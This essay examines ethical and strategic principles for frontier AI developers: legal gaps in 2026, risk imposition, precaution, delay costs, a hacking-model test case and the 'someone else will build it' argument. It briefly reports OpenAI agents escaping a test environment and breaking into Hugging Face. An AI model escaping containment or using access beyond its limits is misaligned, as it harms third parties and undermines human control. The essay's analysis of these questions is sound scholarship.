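# Ethical and strategic principles for AI developers where no law binds them

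## What the law leaves to the developers

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies decide whether to train a stronger model, whether to release one that could help criminals, and whether to use such a model to protect other people's computers. Their choices affect many people who are not their customers, and often no statute or treaty settles them. Philosophers, policy researchers and the companies' own executives have proposed principles for such cases. The ethical principles concern what a developer owes to the people it puts at risk, and the strategic ones concern what will work in a market where rivals are building much the same thing.

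A company that harms someone through carelessness can owe damages under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, whether or not any AI statute exists. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that obeying an AI statute should not shield a company that failed to take reasonable care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes this argument with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But a court judges reasonable care after the harm, so a developer deciding on a release can tell from tort law that a bad outcome may be expensive, but much less about which precautions would be enough. A company also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

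Competition law applies mainly to joint decisions. If several developers agree to slow down together, regulators may treat the agreement as collusion. Amodei has suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, as NDTV Profit noted in *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. A company that slows down alone needs no exemption. Under company law, directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders but have wide discretion over how to meet them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.

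### Binding rules in December 2026

Four statutes aim at frontier developers directly, one European and three American.

The EU AI Act (2024) covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that since August 2025 their providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most capable models must also notify the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that these providers must have outside experts test the model, monitor it once it is on the market and report serious incidents.

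The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in early November. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

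The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems such as recruitment software, but the duties for general-purpose models already applied. It also introduced one of the few outright bans in this field. Since 2 December, no company may put on the EU market a system that generates non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

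In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and notify the state of any critical safety incident within 15 days. From the beginning of 2027, Illinois will impose similar duties under SB 315 and also require independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

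New York's RAISE Act, whose final version the governor signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers, whose models used more than 10^26 computing operations in training. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also register, publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The state currently expects these summaries every quarter. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest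 developers.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. States are acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2 December 2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Federal attempts to override the state laws have so far consisted mainly of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The nearest thing to a federal law is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill whose July version would have barred the states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. The new version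 would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes.

No treaty fills the gap either. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in late November that the EU was considering a global AI deal, but none has been agreed. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit what anyone may build.

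### Decisions that stay open

Most of these duties require developers to describe, publish or report information. Anthropic supported several of the state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". None of the four statutes requires a developer to get a permit before starting a training run, limits how fast capability may rise, or sets a minimum wait between models.

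The legislation that Amodei proposed on 30 November is a fair guide to what current law lacks, since none of it is law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally. Regulators could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work.

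Internal use is the least clear of the decisions left to developers. A company can use a new model in its own research for months before any customer sees it. New York will require regular summaries of the risk, but that requirement doesn't prevent the use. In Europe, it is disputed whether the law applies at all. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act excludes product-oriented research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

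The dispute became concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists consider the Act inapplicable to such pre-release tests. A Commission official said, in a statement printed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market. As of October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction.

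There is a general reason to expect such gaps to last, which legal scholar Simon Chesterman's *From Ethics to Law* (2023) describes as the Collingridge dilemma, set out by Collingridge in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, governments could still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become slow and costly. Chesterman's survey of AI ethics codes suggests, however, that the gap is narrower than one might expect from the number of codes, because calls for accountability, privacy and non-discrimination mostly amount to demands that companies obey existing law. He sees transparency and human control as potential restrictions that go beyond it.

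### Restraint, intervention and the kinds of principle

Where the law leaves a choice open, a developer can depart from business as usual through unilateral restraint or unilateral intervention. Unilateral restraint means slowing, withholding or stopping something the law allows, without waiting for rivals to do the same. Anthropic did this when it postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a large model. Unilateral intervention means acting against a danger that others create, without a legal duty or public mandate to do so. For example, a developer might repair flaws in other organisations' software because it expects a rival's model to exploit them. Restraint limits the risk from the developer's own conduct, while intervention involves the developer in the affairs of other people, who may not have asked for it.

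Developers and their critics appeal to five kinds of norm when they argue about either, and the five differ in what gives them force.

A law binds because a public authority can enforce it, as New York will be able to enforce the 72-hour deadline. A non-binding standard can't be enforced in its own right, but it can still matter a good deal in practice. The European Commission describes its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models as "not legally binding" but says they will guide its enforcement, so companies have good reason to read them closely.

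Where no law applies, a company's promise is binding, if at all, because the company made it. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Olle Häggström, who quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calls the period hopelessly short. Anthropic adopted the commitment "as an experiment", which leaves the company free to end it.

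A moral principle is a claim about what is right, whether or not anyone has enacted or promised it, such as "Do not expose people to a grave danger without their agreement." A strategic principle is a claim about what will achieve a result, given how others are likely to respond. For example, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, if the United States paused and China did not, the risk from AI might not fall, because Chinese models would catch up and pose the danger instead.

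That last argument rests entirely on the predictions that Chinese companies are near the frontier, that they would carry on, and that their models would be no safer. Evidence could overturn any of these. Even someone who accepted all three could still think it wrong for an American company to be the one that endangers people. Whether an action is right is a separate question from whether it will work against rivals. Sabotaging a competitor might be very effective but wrong, and a company that rightly held back a dangerous product might lose the market to someone less careful.

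Developers often make ethical and strategic claims together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns in a single sentence that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is "reckless". The claims about lost benefits and recklessness are moral, while the claim about authoritarian powers depends on a forecast of what they would do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

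Mowshowitz wants Amodei to separate these reasons by answering a question from the writer Scott Alexander: would an indefinite pause be desirable if it included every relevant party? If Amodei says yes, his objection to pausing is strategic, and a reliable agreement among all the developers would remove it. If he says no, he can't rely on the fear of authoritarian rivals and has to defend continued development on its benefits and safety alone. The question is also worth asking any developer that cites its competitors.

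If a developer's duty is to minimize the total danger, the ethical argument depends on a strategic forecast of how rivals will behave, and a mistaken forecast leads to a mistaken view of what the developer should do. The forecast matters much less if the duty includes a side constraint, a limit the developer may not cross even to bring about good results. Much of the disagreement over restraint is about which kind of duty a developer has.

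### The test case

A hypothetical case makes it possible to compare the principles on the same facts. A developer has finished training a model that can find and exploit software flaws at scale. Given the code of a widely used program, the model can find security flaws and write working attacks on them faster than human specialists could. The program's maintainers could use the same ability to find and repair the flaws first. The developer is six months ahead of two rivals, and no law forbids it to release the model or train a successor.

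Other law still applies. The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes, includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, if it could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage. From January a large developer operating in New York would have to cover that risk in its published framework. It would then still have to choose among six options:

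- It can release the model to anyone who will pay, with whatever safeguards against misuse it has built.
- It can stage the release, starting with a small group of customers it has checked and widening access as it learns how they use the model.
- It can withhold the model from everyone outside the company. It then has to decide separately whether its own staff may use it.
- It can pause the successor, so that no stronger model follows until its safeguards have improved.
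- It can arm defenders, by giving the model, or a list of the flaws it finds, to the people who maintain hospitals' networks, banks' systems and common software.
- It can obstruct its rivals, to delay the day when they have the same capability. The means run from lobbying for export controls, which is lawful, to breaking into their computers, which is a crime.

Withholding the model and pausing the successor are forms of restraint, and a staged release is a milder form. Arming defenders and obstructing rivals are forms of intervention. A developer can choose only one of general release, staged release and withholding at a time, but it can pause the successor alongside any of them. Arming defenders can look much like the first stage of a staged release, but a staged release is meant to end with general access, while a developer that arms defenders may never intend to sell the model.

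The developer has to choose without being sure how long its lead is (six months is an estimate), what safeguards rivals will attach to their own models, or how quickly defenders would repair the flaws they learned about.

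## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

Almost anything the developer in the test case does will put some people in danger, and it will have asked very few of them. Philosophers call this risk imposition: exposing people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still imposed a risk on everyone he passed. Applied to frontier AI, the objection has four steps:

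1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk without their consent or an adequate justification.
2. Frontier development exposes almost everyone to a serious risk.
3. Hardly anyone has consented to it.
4. Frontier developers therefore need an adequate justification, and must stop if they have none.

This conclusion requires developers to justify the risk they impose, instead of requiring their critics to prove that the danger is real. It does not require developers to stop.

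Oberdiek (2017) observes in *Imposing Risk* that although disease and natural disaster have always threatened people, people create most of the risks of industrial life and impose them on each other. It therefore makes sense to ask whether they may do so, and to demand reasons. Oberdiek also holds that an impermissible risk wrongs a person even if no harm comes of it, because it takes away safe options. Setting a trap on a path, for example, removes the option of stepping there safely, even if nobody ever steps there.

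Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2018, doubts that people object to risk because it takes away their options. Suppose a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. None of the patient's choices has become less safe, but the surgeon has plainly put him in danger. An AI catastrophe would be more like the sponge than the trap, since most people couldn't avoid it by choosing differently. The claim against developers is easier to defend if it rests on the risk that they get people killed, rather than on lost options.

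How much danger frontier development creates depends on the kind of harm. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a company can harm outsiders merely by testing a model. Some writers predict that everyone will almost certainly die if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), while others think this very unlikely. A developer may reply that its own care lowers the total risk, but whether it does depends on what its rivals would do.

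The claim that people have not consented is harder to dispute. A customer who accepts a chatbot's terms of service has hardly agreed to a chance of catastrophe, and people who never use the product have not accepted even those terms. Whether a government could consent for them is a separate question.

### Why the rule would also forbid driving

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. Sobel's *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* makes the same point about planes flying overhead, and *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* makes it about lighting a fire without the consent of everyone downwind.

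Strict rights theories offer no principled basis for the obvious repair, which is to ignore probabilities below some limit. Nozick saw this difficulty, and Hansson (2004) takes it up in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. People who believe in strict rights think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Because they recognise no minimum size of harm, they have no reason within their theory to set a minimum probability. Nozick relied a good deal on compensation. He thought a community may forbid a dangerous activity if it compensates people the ban disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who may not drive. Compensation is of little use against the worst AI risks, because they might leave nobody to provide or receive it.

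Consent doesn't solve the problem either. Hansson points out that if everyone had to agree, each person could veto a neighbour's car or coal fire, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". Asking what people would agree to under ideal conditions doesn't remove the difficulty, because reasonable people follow different rules when they decide under risk.

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and tries to say when other considerations override it. He allows people to impose risks on each other when each person gets benefits in return for the risks they accept. If everybody may drive, for example, each person accepts a risk from the others and gets the same freedom in return. The risk and the benefit can also come from different sources. Someone who lives beside a factory and never buys its product may buy the product of a distant factory that pollutes other people's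 air. If total benefits only had to exceed total risks, a factory could endanger its neighbours to enrich people elsewhere. But requiring each risky act to benefit everyone it endangers is too strict, because a stranger's car journey does nothing for the pedestrian he might hit.

Such a system could still leave one class with nearly all the dangerous work and very little of the benefit, so Hansson adds a fairness condition. His final rule allows people to expose someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

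This rule permits driving, and probably much of the ordinary AI business, including chatbots that sometimes give bad advice, since most people use software that others wrote and put up with its defects. Frontier development fits the rule less well. A pedestrian can become a driver, but almost nobody can train a frontier model, so what people get in return for the risk has to be something else, such as better medicine or cheaper services. Those benefits may be large, but no existing arrangement assures each person at risk of a fair share.

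*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes sorting the people concerned by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looking for troubling combinations. A developer's executives do all three, but a farmer who never uses AI might only bear the risk, for example if an AI-assisted attack could empty the bank that holds the farmer's savings.

Oberdiek answers a similar worry about Amish farmers, who reject modern transport but have to live near cars. He argues that they still gain from a general freedom to impose risks of that kind, so they can't reasonably object to other activities with the same risk profile. This is plausible for fraud or faulty software. But no familiar private business carries a risk of killing everyone, so the farmers don't already gain from a comparable freedom.

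Driving and frontier AI development also fail in different ways. Hansson gives the example of seat belts that cut a region's yearly road deaths from 400 to 300. With that many accidents, legislators can rely on the average and correct a bad rule. He notes that an extreme event such as a nuclear war can't average out in this way. His reply therefore defends driving without justifying frontier development. A developer that relied on it would have to show that the people it endangers get a fair return, and even that might not be enough for the worst outcomes.

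### Before or after the outcome

Under T. M. Scanlon's moral theory of contractualism, an action is right if the agent could justify it to each person affected, and many people's small benefits can't together outweigh one person's grave loss. Contractualists disagree about whether to assess each person's complaint about a risk before anyone knows the outcome (ex ante) or in light of it (ex post).

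Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's expected value is 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. Frick would choose the second because he could tell each child that it was their best bet. An ex post contractualist objects that about a thousand children will almost certainly die, and that a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg.

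Rüger thinks Frick's view gives too much weight to ignorance. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either shoot the one hostage whose box won't stop a bullet, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive but be disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and you can't tell who is in the weak one, each hostage's expected value is about 9.6 if the villain kills one and 9.5 if he disfigures 25, so Frick's method favours letting him kill one. Rüger can't see why hiding who is in the weak box should change what you ought to do.

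The example is artificial, but the developer in the test case is in much the same position. It knows that releasing the model to everyone will probably harm some hospital or bank, but it doesn't know which one. To an ex post contractualist, the probable victim's complaint counts heavily against release. On Frick's view, each person's small risk might be worth taking in return for more secure software. But Frick excuses ignorance only when finding out more would be unreasonably burdensome. This developer can easily learn who is most exposed because its model finds security flaws quickly, so it can't use ignorance to justify a general release.

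The dispute looks different when a risk would kill either everyone or no one. The ex post case against the risky vaccine depends on the near-certainty that some child will die. A 1% risk of human extinction will most likely kill nobody, so it is less clear how much weight an ex post contractualist should give to the complaint everyone would have if extinction occurred. An ex ante contractualist would discount each person's complaint against death to one-hundredth of its full weight and compare it with whatever that person stands to gain.

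Several writers have tried to improve on both views. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* would discount a complaint only when the harm was objectively unlikely, not when it merely seemed unlikely because of ignorance. That could matter for AI, because a finished model may already have a dangerous tendency that its developer has failed to detect, in which case the low probability reflects only the developer's ignorance. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the eventual victims of a justified risk deserve compensation. A developer that defends a release on the ground that everyone can expect to benefit should have to say what it would owe the people who end up harmed.

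### Precaution and its conditions

All this assumes that someone can put rough numbers on the outcomes. The precautionary principle is meant for cases where nobody can. Under its strong form, a lack of certainty about a serious harm is a reason to act against that harm.

The best-known version for catastrophes comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who called it the Rawlsian core precautionary principle, as Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, recount. It tells decision-makers to use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurdly cautious as a general rule, since it would keep people at home to avoid being struck by a bus. Gardiner, following John Rawls, therefore limits it to cases that meet these conditions:

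- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that nobody could accept.
- The outcomes in question are realistic possibilities and not fantasies.

Frontier AI plausibly meets maximin's conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. People disagree about whether extinction is a realistic possibility, but large cyberattacks clearly are. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because whether the gains from AI are small enough to forgo depends on whether one expects mainly better chatbots or a cure for cancer. Maximin also requires a cautious option whose worst outcome is tolerable, and stopping AI development is such an option only if the world is reasonably safe without more AI.

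In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected more broadly that a principle forbidding every course that might cause serious harm also forbids inaction, since inaction has dangers too. Banning a pesticide may bring back a disease, and halting AI may leave one uncured.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Daniel Steel replies that a precaution must be proportional, which involves two tests. The first is consistency, which requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution does not also rule it out. The second is efficiency, which requires decision-makers to prefer, among the precautions that pass the first test, those with lesser side effects. These tests remove the paralysis in many cases. If a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to justify a safeguard, and no equally plausible route leads from the safeguard to a catastrophe,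 the principle gives a definite answer.

Delaying a hacking model's general release for some months while maintainers fix their software looks proportional in this sense. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI is much harder to justify, because losing the cures AI would bring could itself be a catastrophe.

### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make AI risk a subject of study, makes the strongest case that people would agree to the risk. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

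His simplest calculation assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

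Developers can usually delay a system instead of abandoning it, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In most of his scenarios, the best delay is a few years at most. In many, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less scrupulous developers or making the public less willing to pause again later.

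The timing results depend on a simplification that overstates the harm of waiting. The model uses a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. The real rate is about 1 in 130 (170,000 deaths a day among some 8 billion people), because most people aren't yet old. At the real rate, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points, even if superintelligence would have ended all death at the start of that year.

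Bostrom counts only people alive now. The preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that other important factors would affect the best date overall. One obvious factor is the lives of future generations, which extinction would prevent. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headlined his summary in *Import AI 445* (2026) "so we should go for it", without that caution. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

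Launching AGI differs from risky surgery because it imposes the risk on people who haven't agreed to it. A patient may accept a 30% chance of dying in an operation, but a surgeon may not operate without consent, even if the odds seem good. The people affected by a launch also have different interests. Bostrom accepts that the old, sick and poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so no single date is best for everyone. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole, which is a reason not to let a few people decide how much risk everyone else takes.

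Still, any honest justification has to account for the harm of delay. A terminally ill person has a serious objection to a needless pause, and a developer that ignored that objection would make the same mistake as one that ignored the risk.

### What a numerical limit would require

Regulators of other dangerous industries have long had to decide how much risk is too much. The UK Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry may normally impose on a member of the public. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier AI gave everyone a 1% chance of dying each year. That would be 100 times the limit, and among 8 billion people it would mean 80 million expected deaths a year. Over ten years, each person's chance of dying from it would be nearly 10%, compared with about 0.1% at the limit.

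The comparison, if anything, favours AI, because the limit covers the risk to one person and ignores whether everyone would die together. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, the Executive suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that anything more frequent than once in 5,000 years is intolerable. However, someone who accepts Bostrom's estimate that AI could add centuries to people's lives could reasonably want a higher limit for AI, since factories rarely offer their neighbours a comparable benefit.

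*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes such limits as risk thresholds, which state the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. Setting one means deciding which harms to count, how to weigh benefits, how much safety measures may cost and how to handle uncertainty. In 2024 the leading companies appeared to have no risk thresholds. They used capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but a company that sets one without estimating the resulting risk can't know whether the threshold is strict enough.

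To connect a risk limit to a model's abilities, a developer would have to trace each step from ability to harm. For a hacking model, the developer would estimate how many criminals could get access to the model, how much more damage they could do with it, and how many targets would still have unrepaired flaws. It could then work out the level of hacking ability at which the expected damage would pass the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds this way to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until the risk estimates improve. Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also gives the company a motive to produce a low estimate.

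The estimates are poor, and better statistics won't quickly improve them. Airlines can count crashes, and US regulators can ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to count. Attackers also change their methods in response to safeguards. Testing doesn't make up for the missing record, because nobody can run realistic trials of a worldwide catastrophe. Even if they could, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.

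The experts may also be wrong. Hansson observes that for everyone else, the chance of such a mistake can make up most of the risk. Suppose a developer calculates a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, well within the limit of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that its reasoning is mistaken and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall risk is about 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

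Many industries also have a rule that needs less precise numbers: operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer can ask whether a safer option with most of the same benefit is available, even if it doesn't know whether the remaining risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

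### The verdict on the test case

General release fails on that question. It would give criminals a tool for attacking hospitals and banks that never agreed to the risk, and giving the model to software maintainers first would provide nearly all of the security benefit. The harm from delay doesn't justify general release either, because the deaths Bostrom counts are from diseases that superintelligence might cure, and withholding a hacking tool for some months would do little to delay those cures.

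Arming defenders is the easiest option to justify, because the people who run vulnerable systems benefit. The developer still has to keep the list of flaws from leaking, since attackers could use it before the repairs are done. A staged release is acceptable if the developer widens access only as the repairs proceed. Withholding the model removes the danger from customers' use but not from staff use, so a developer that keeps the model in-house must also justify how its staff use it. Lobbying for export controls imposes no comparable risk, but breaking into rivals' computers does, and the rivals' customers haven't agreed to it.

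The more capable successor is the hard case because both its benefits and its risks are larger. The principle requires the developer to pause until it can give the people it endangers a justification that doesn't depend on its own unchecked estimate of the odds. It must then resume, because delay also harms people.

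## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A developer that has to justify the risk it imposes may reply that people would face the same risk without it, because a rival would build the same system. This is the replaceability argument. In its weak version, it is meant to show that building is permissible:

1. If this developer abstains, another will build an equally dangerous system equally soon.
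2. Abstaining would therefore leave nobody better off.
3. A developer may do anything that leaves nobody worse off than abstaining would.
4. The developer may therefore build the system.

The strong version is meant to show that a careful developer has a duty to build:

1. If careful developers abstain, a careless one will build the system.
2. The total risk is lower with a careful developer in the field than without one.
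3. A developer ought to do whatever makes the total risk lowest.
4. A careful developer therefore ought to build the system.

A company can't rely on both versions of the argument at once, because if a rival could fully replace it, its care would not lower the total risk. Both versions also assume that only results matter.

### Whether making no difference is an excuse

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) considers a scientist who could take a job working on chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover observes that if this excuse works, it works for almost any evil job, because someone is always willing to be a contract killer or run a gas chamber.

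Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't refute the scientist. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, argues that the answer depends on how fully one describes the act. It would be bad if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But if scientists take such jobs only when equally good scientists would otherwise take them, the amount of research stays the same, however many follow that rule. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous, because a state that disarmed without considering its rivals' reactions might be destroyed.

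Glover is more hopeful about the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down a weapons job can look for more useful work that the other applicants might never have done. His refusal may make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover concedes that these effects may be too small to matter if the scientist is obscure and has a large family to support. A frontier developer is in a very different position because rivals, investors and legislators watch what it does, and it has other uses for its staff and computers.

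A developer might still say that its own effect on the industry's pace is tiny. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains that this kind of excuse is troublesome for people who judge acts only by their results, because they can condemn an act only if it makes a difference. Glover answers with a story about a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes just one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers end up just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. Similarly, if ten companies each pressure the industry into shortening safety testing by a week, testers lose ten weeks.

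Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes a case closer to the strong version. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can get a job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams doubts that this is the right answer, because it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. He connects this idea with integrity, the value of living by one's own convictions.

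Glover isn't persuaded by Williams's view, which he compares with a principle he takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world but not through me. If a person follows this principle when it makes the outcome worse, he keeps himself out of the wrongdoing, but other people suffer as a result. Glover thinks we can admire someone who can't bring himself to do a terrible thing and still believe that he made the wrong decision.

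An engineer at a frontier developer may have much the same reason to refuse as George, but it is less clear that a company has convictions of the kind Williams wanted to protect. The comparison also fails in a way that matters for the strong version. George could reduce the danger by working slowly, but a developer that hopes to influence its rivals can't do the same, because it has to build models that compete with theirs.

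Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make". *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* discusses his example of the Allied airmen who bombed Dresden. One airman may have had no effect on the number of people killed, but he has a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks. Kutz's view is a good answer to an engineer who says that any competent colleague could have done her work. It is harder to apply to rival companies, because they are not carrying out a plan together.

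Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a lower bar for complicity, which they define as contributing to someone else's wrong. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a contributor can be to blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. Blame depends on how bad the wrong is, whether the contributor acted knowingly and voluntarily, and how much the contribution mattered. A developer that publishes a training method, knowing that a reckless rival will use it, could therefore be complicit even if it hopes the rival fails. If the rival could easily have found the method elsewhere, the developer's contribution mattered less and it is less to blame, though not necessarily blameless.

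Lepora and Goodin (2015) also accept that complicity, while still wrong in itself, can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. This could justify the strong version, but a careful developer would have to show that it couldn't lower the risk as much by other means, such as safety research on less capable models or campaigning for regulation. It doesn't justify the weak version, because doing what a rival would have done anyway achieves no greater good.

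### How complete the replacement would be

Even if only results mattered, the argument would depend on an accurate forecast of what rivals would do. A company that leaves the field frees engineers, investment and computer chips, and its rivals will pick up some of them. But some engineers may go into other work, and some investors may put their money elsewhere. The remaining companies would also have one fewer competitor to keep up with, so they might build the same system later or with more testing.

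The argument that someone else will build it anyway can overlook delay. If the next developer would finish a year later, holding back delays the system by a year. That delay helps if people use it, for example to repair software, improve safeguards or pass a law.

It also matters whether a new entrant makes its rivals go faster. If it does, the forecast that they will build the system anyway partly reflects the entrant's own effect on them.

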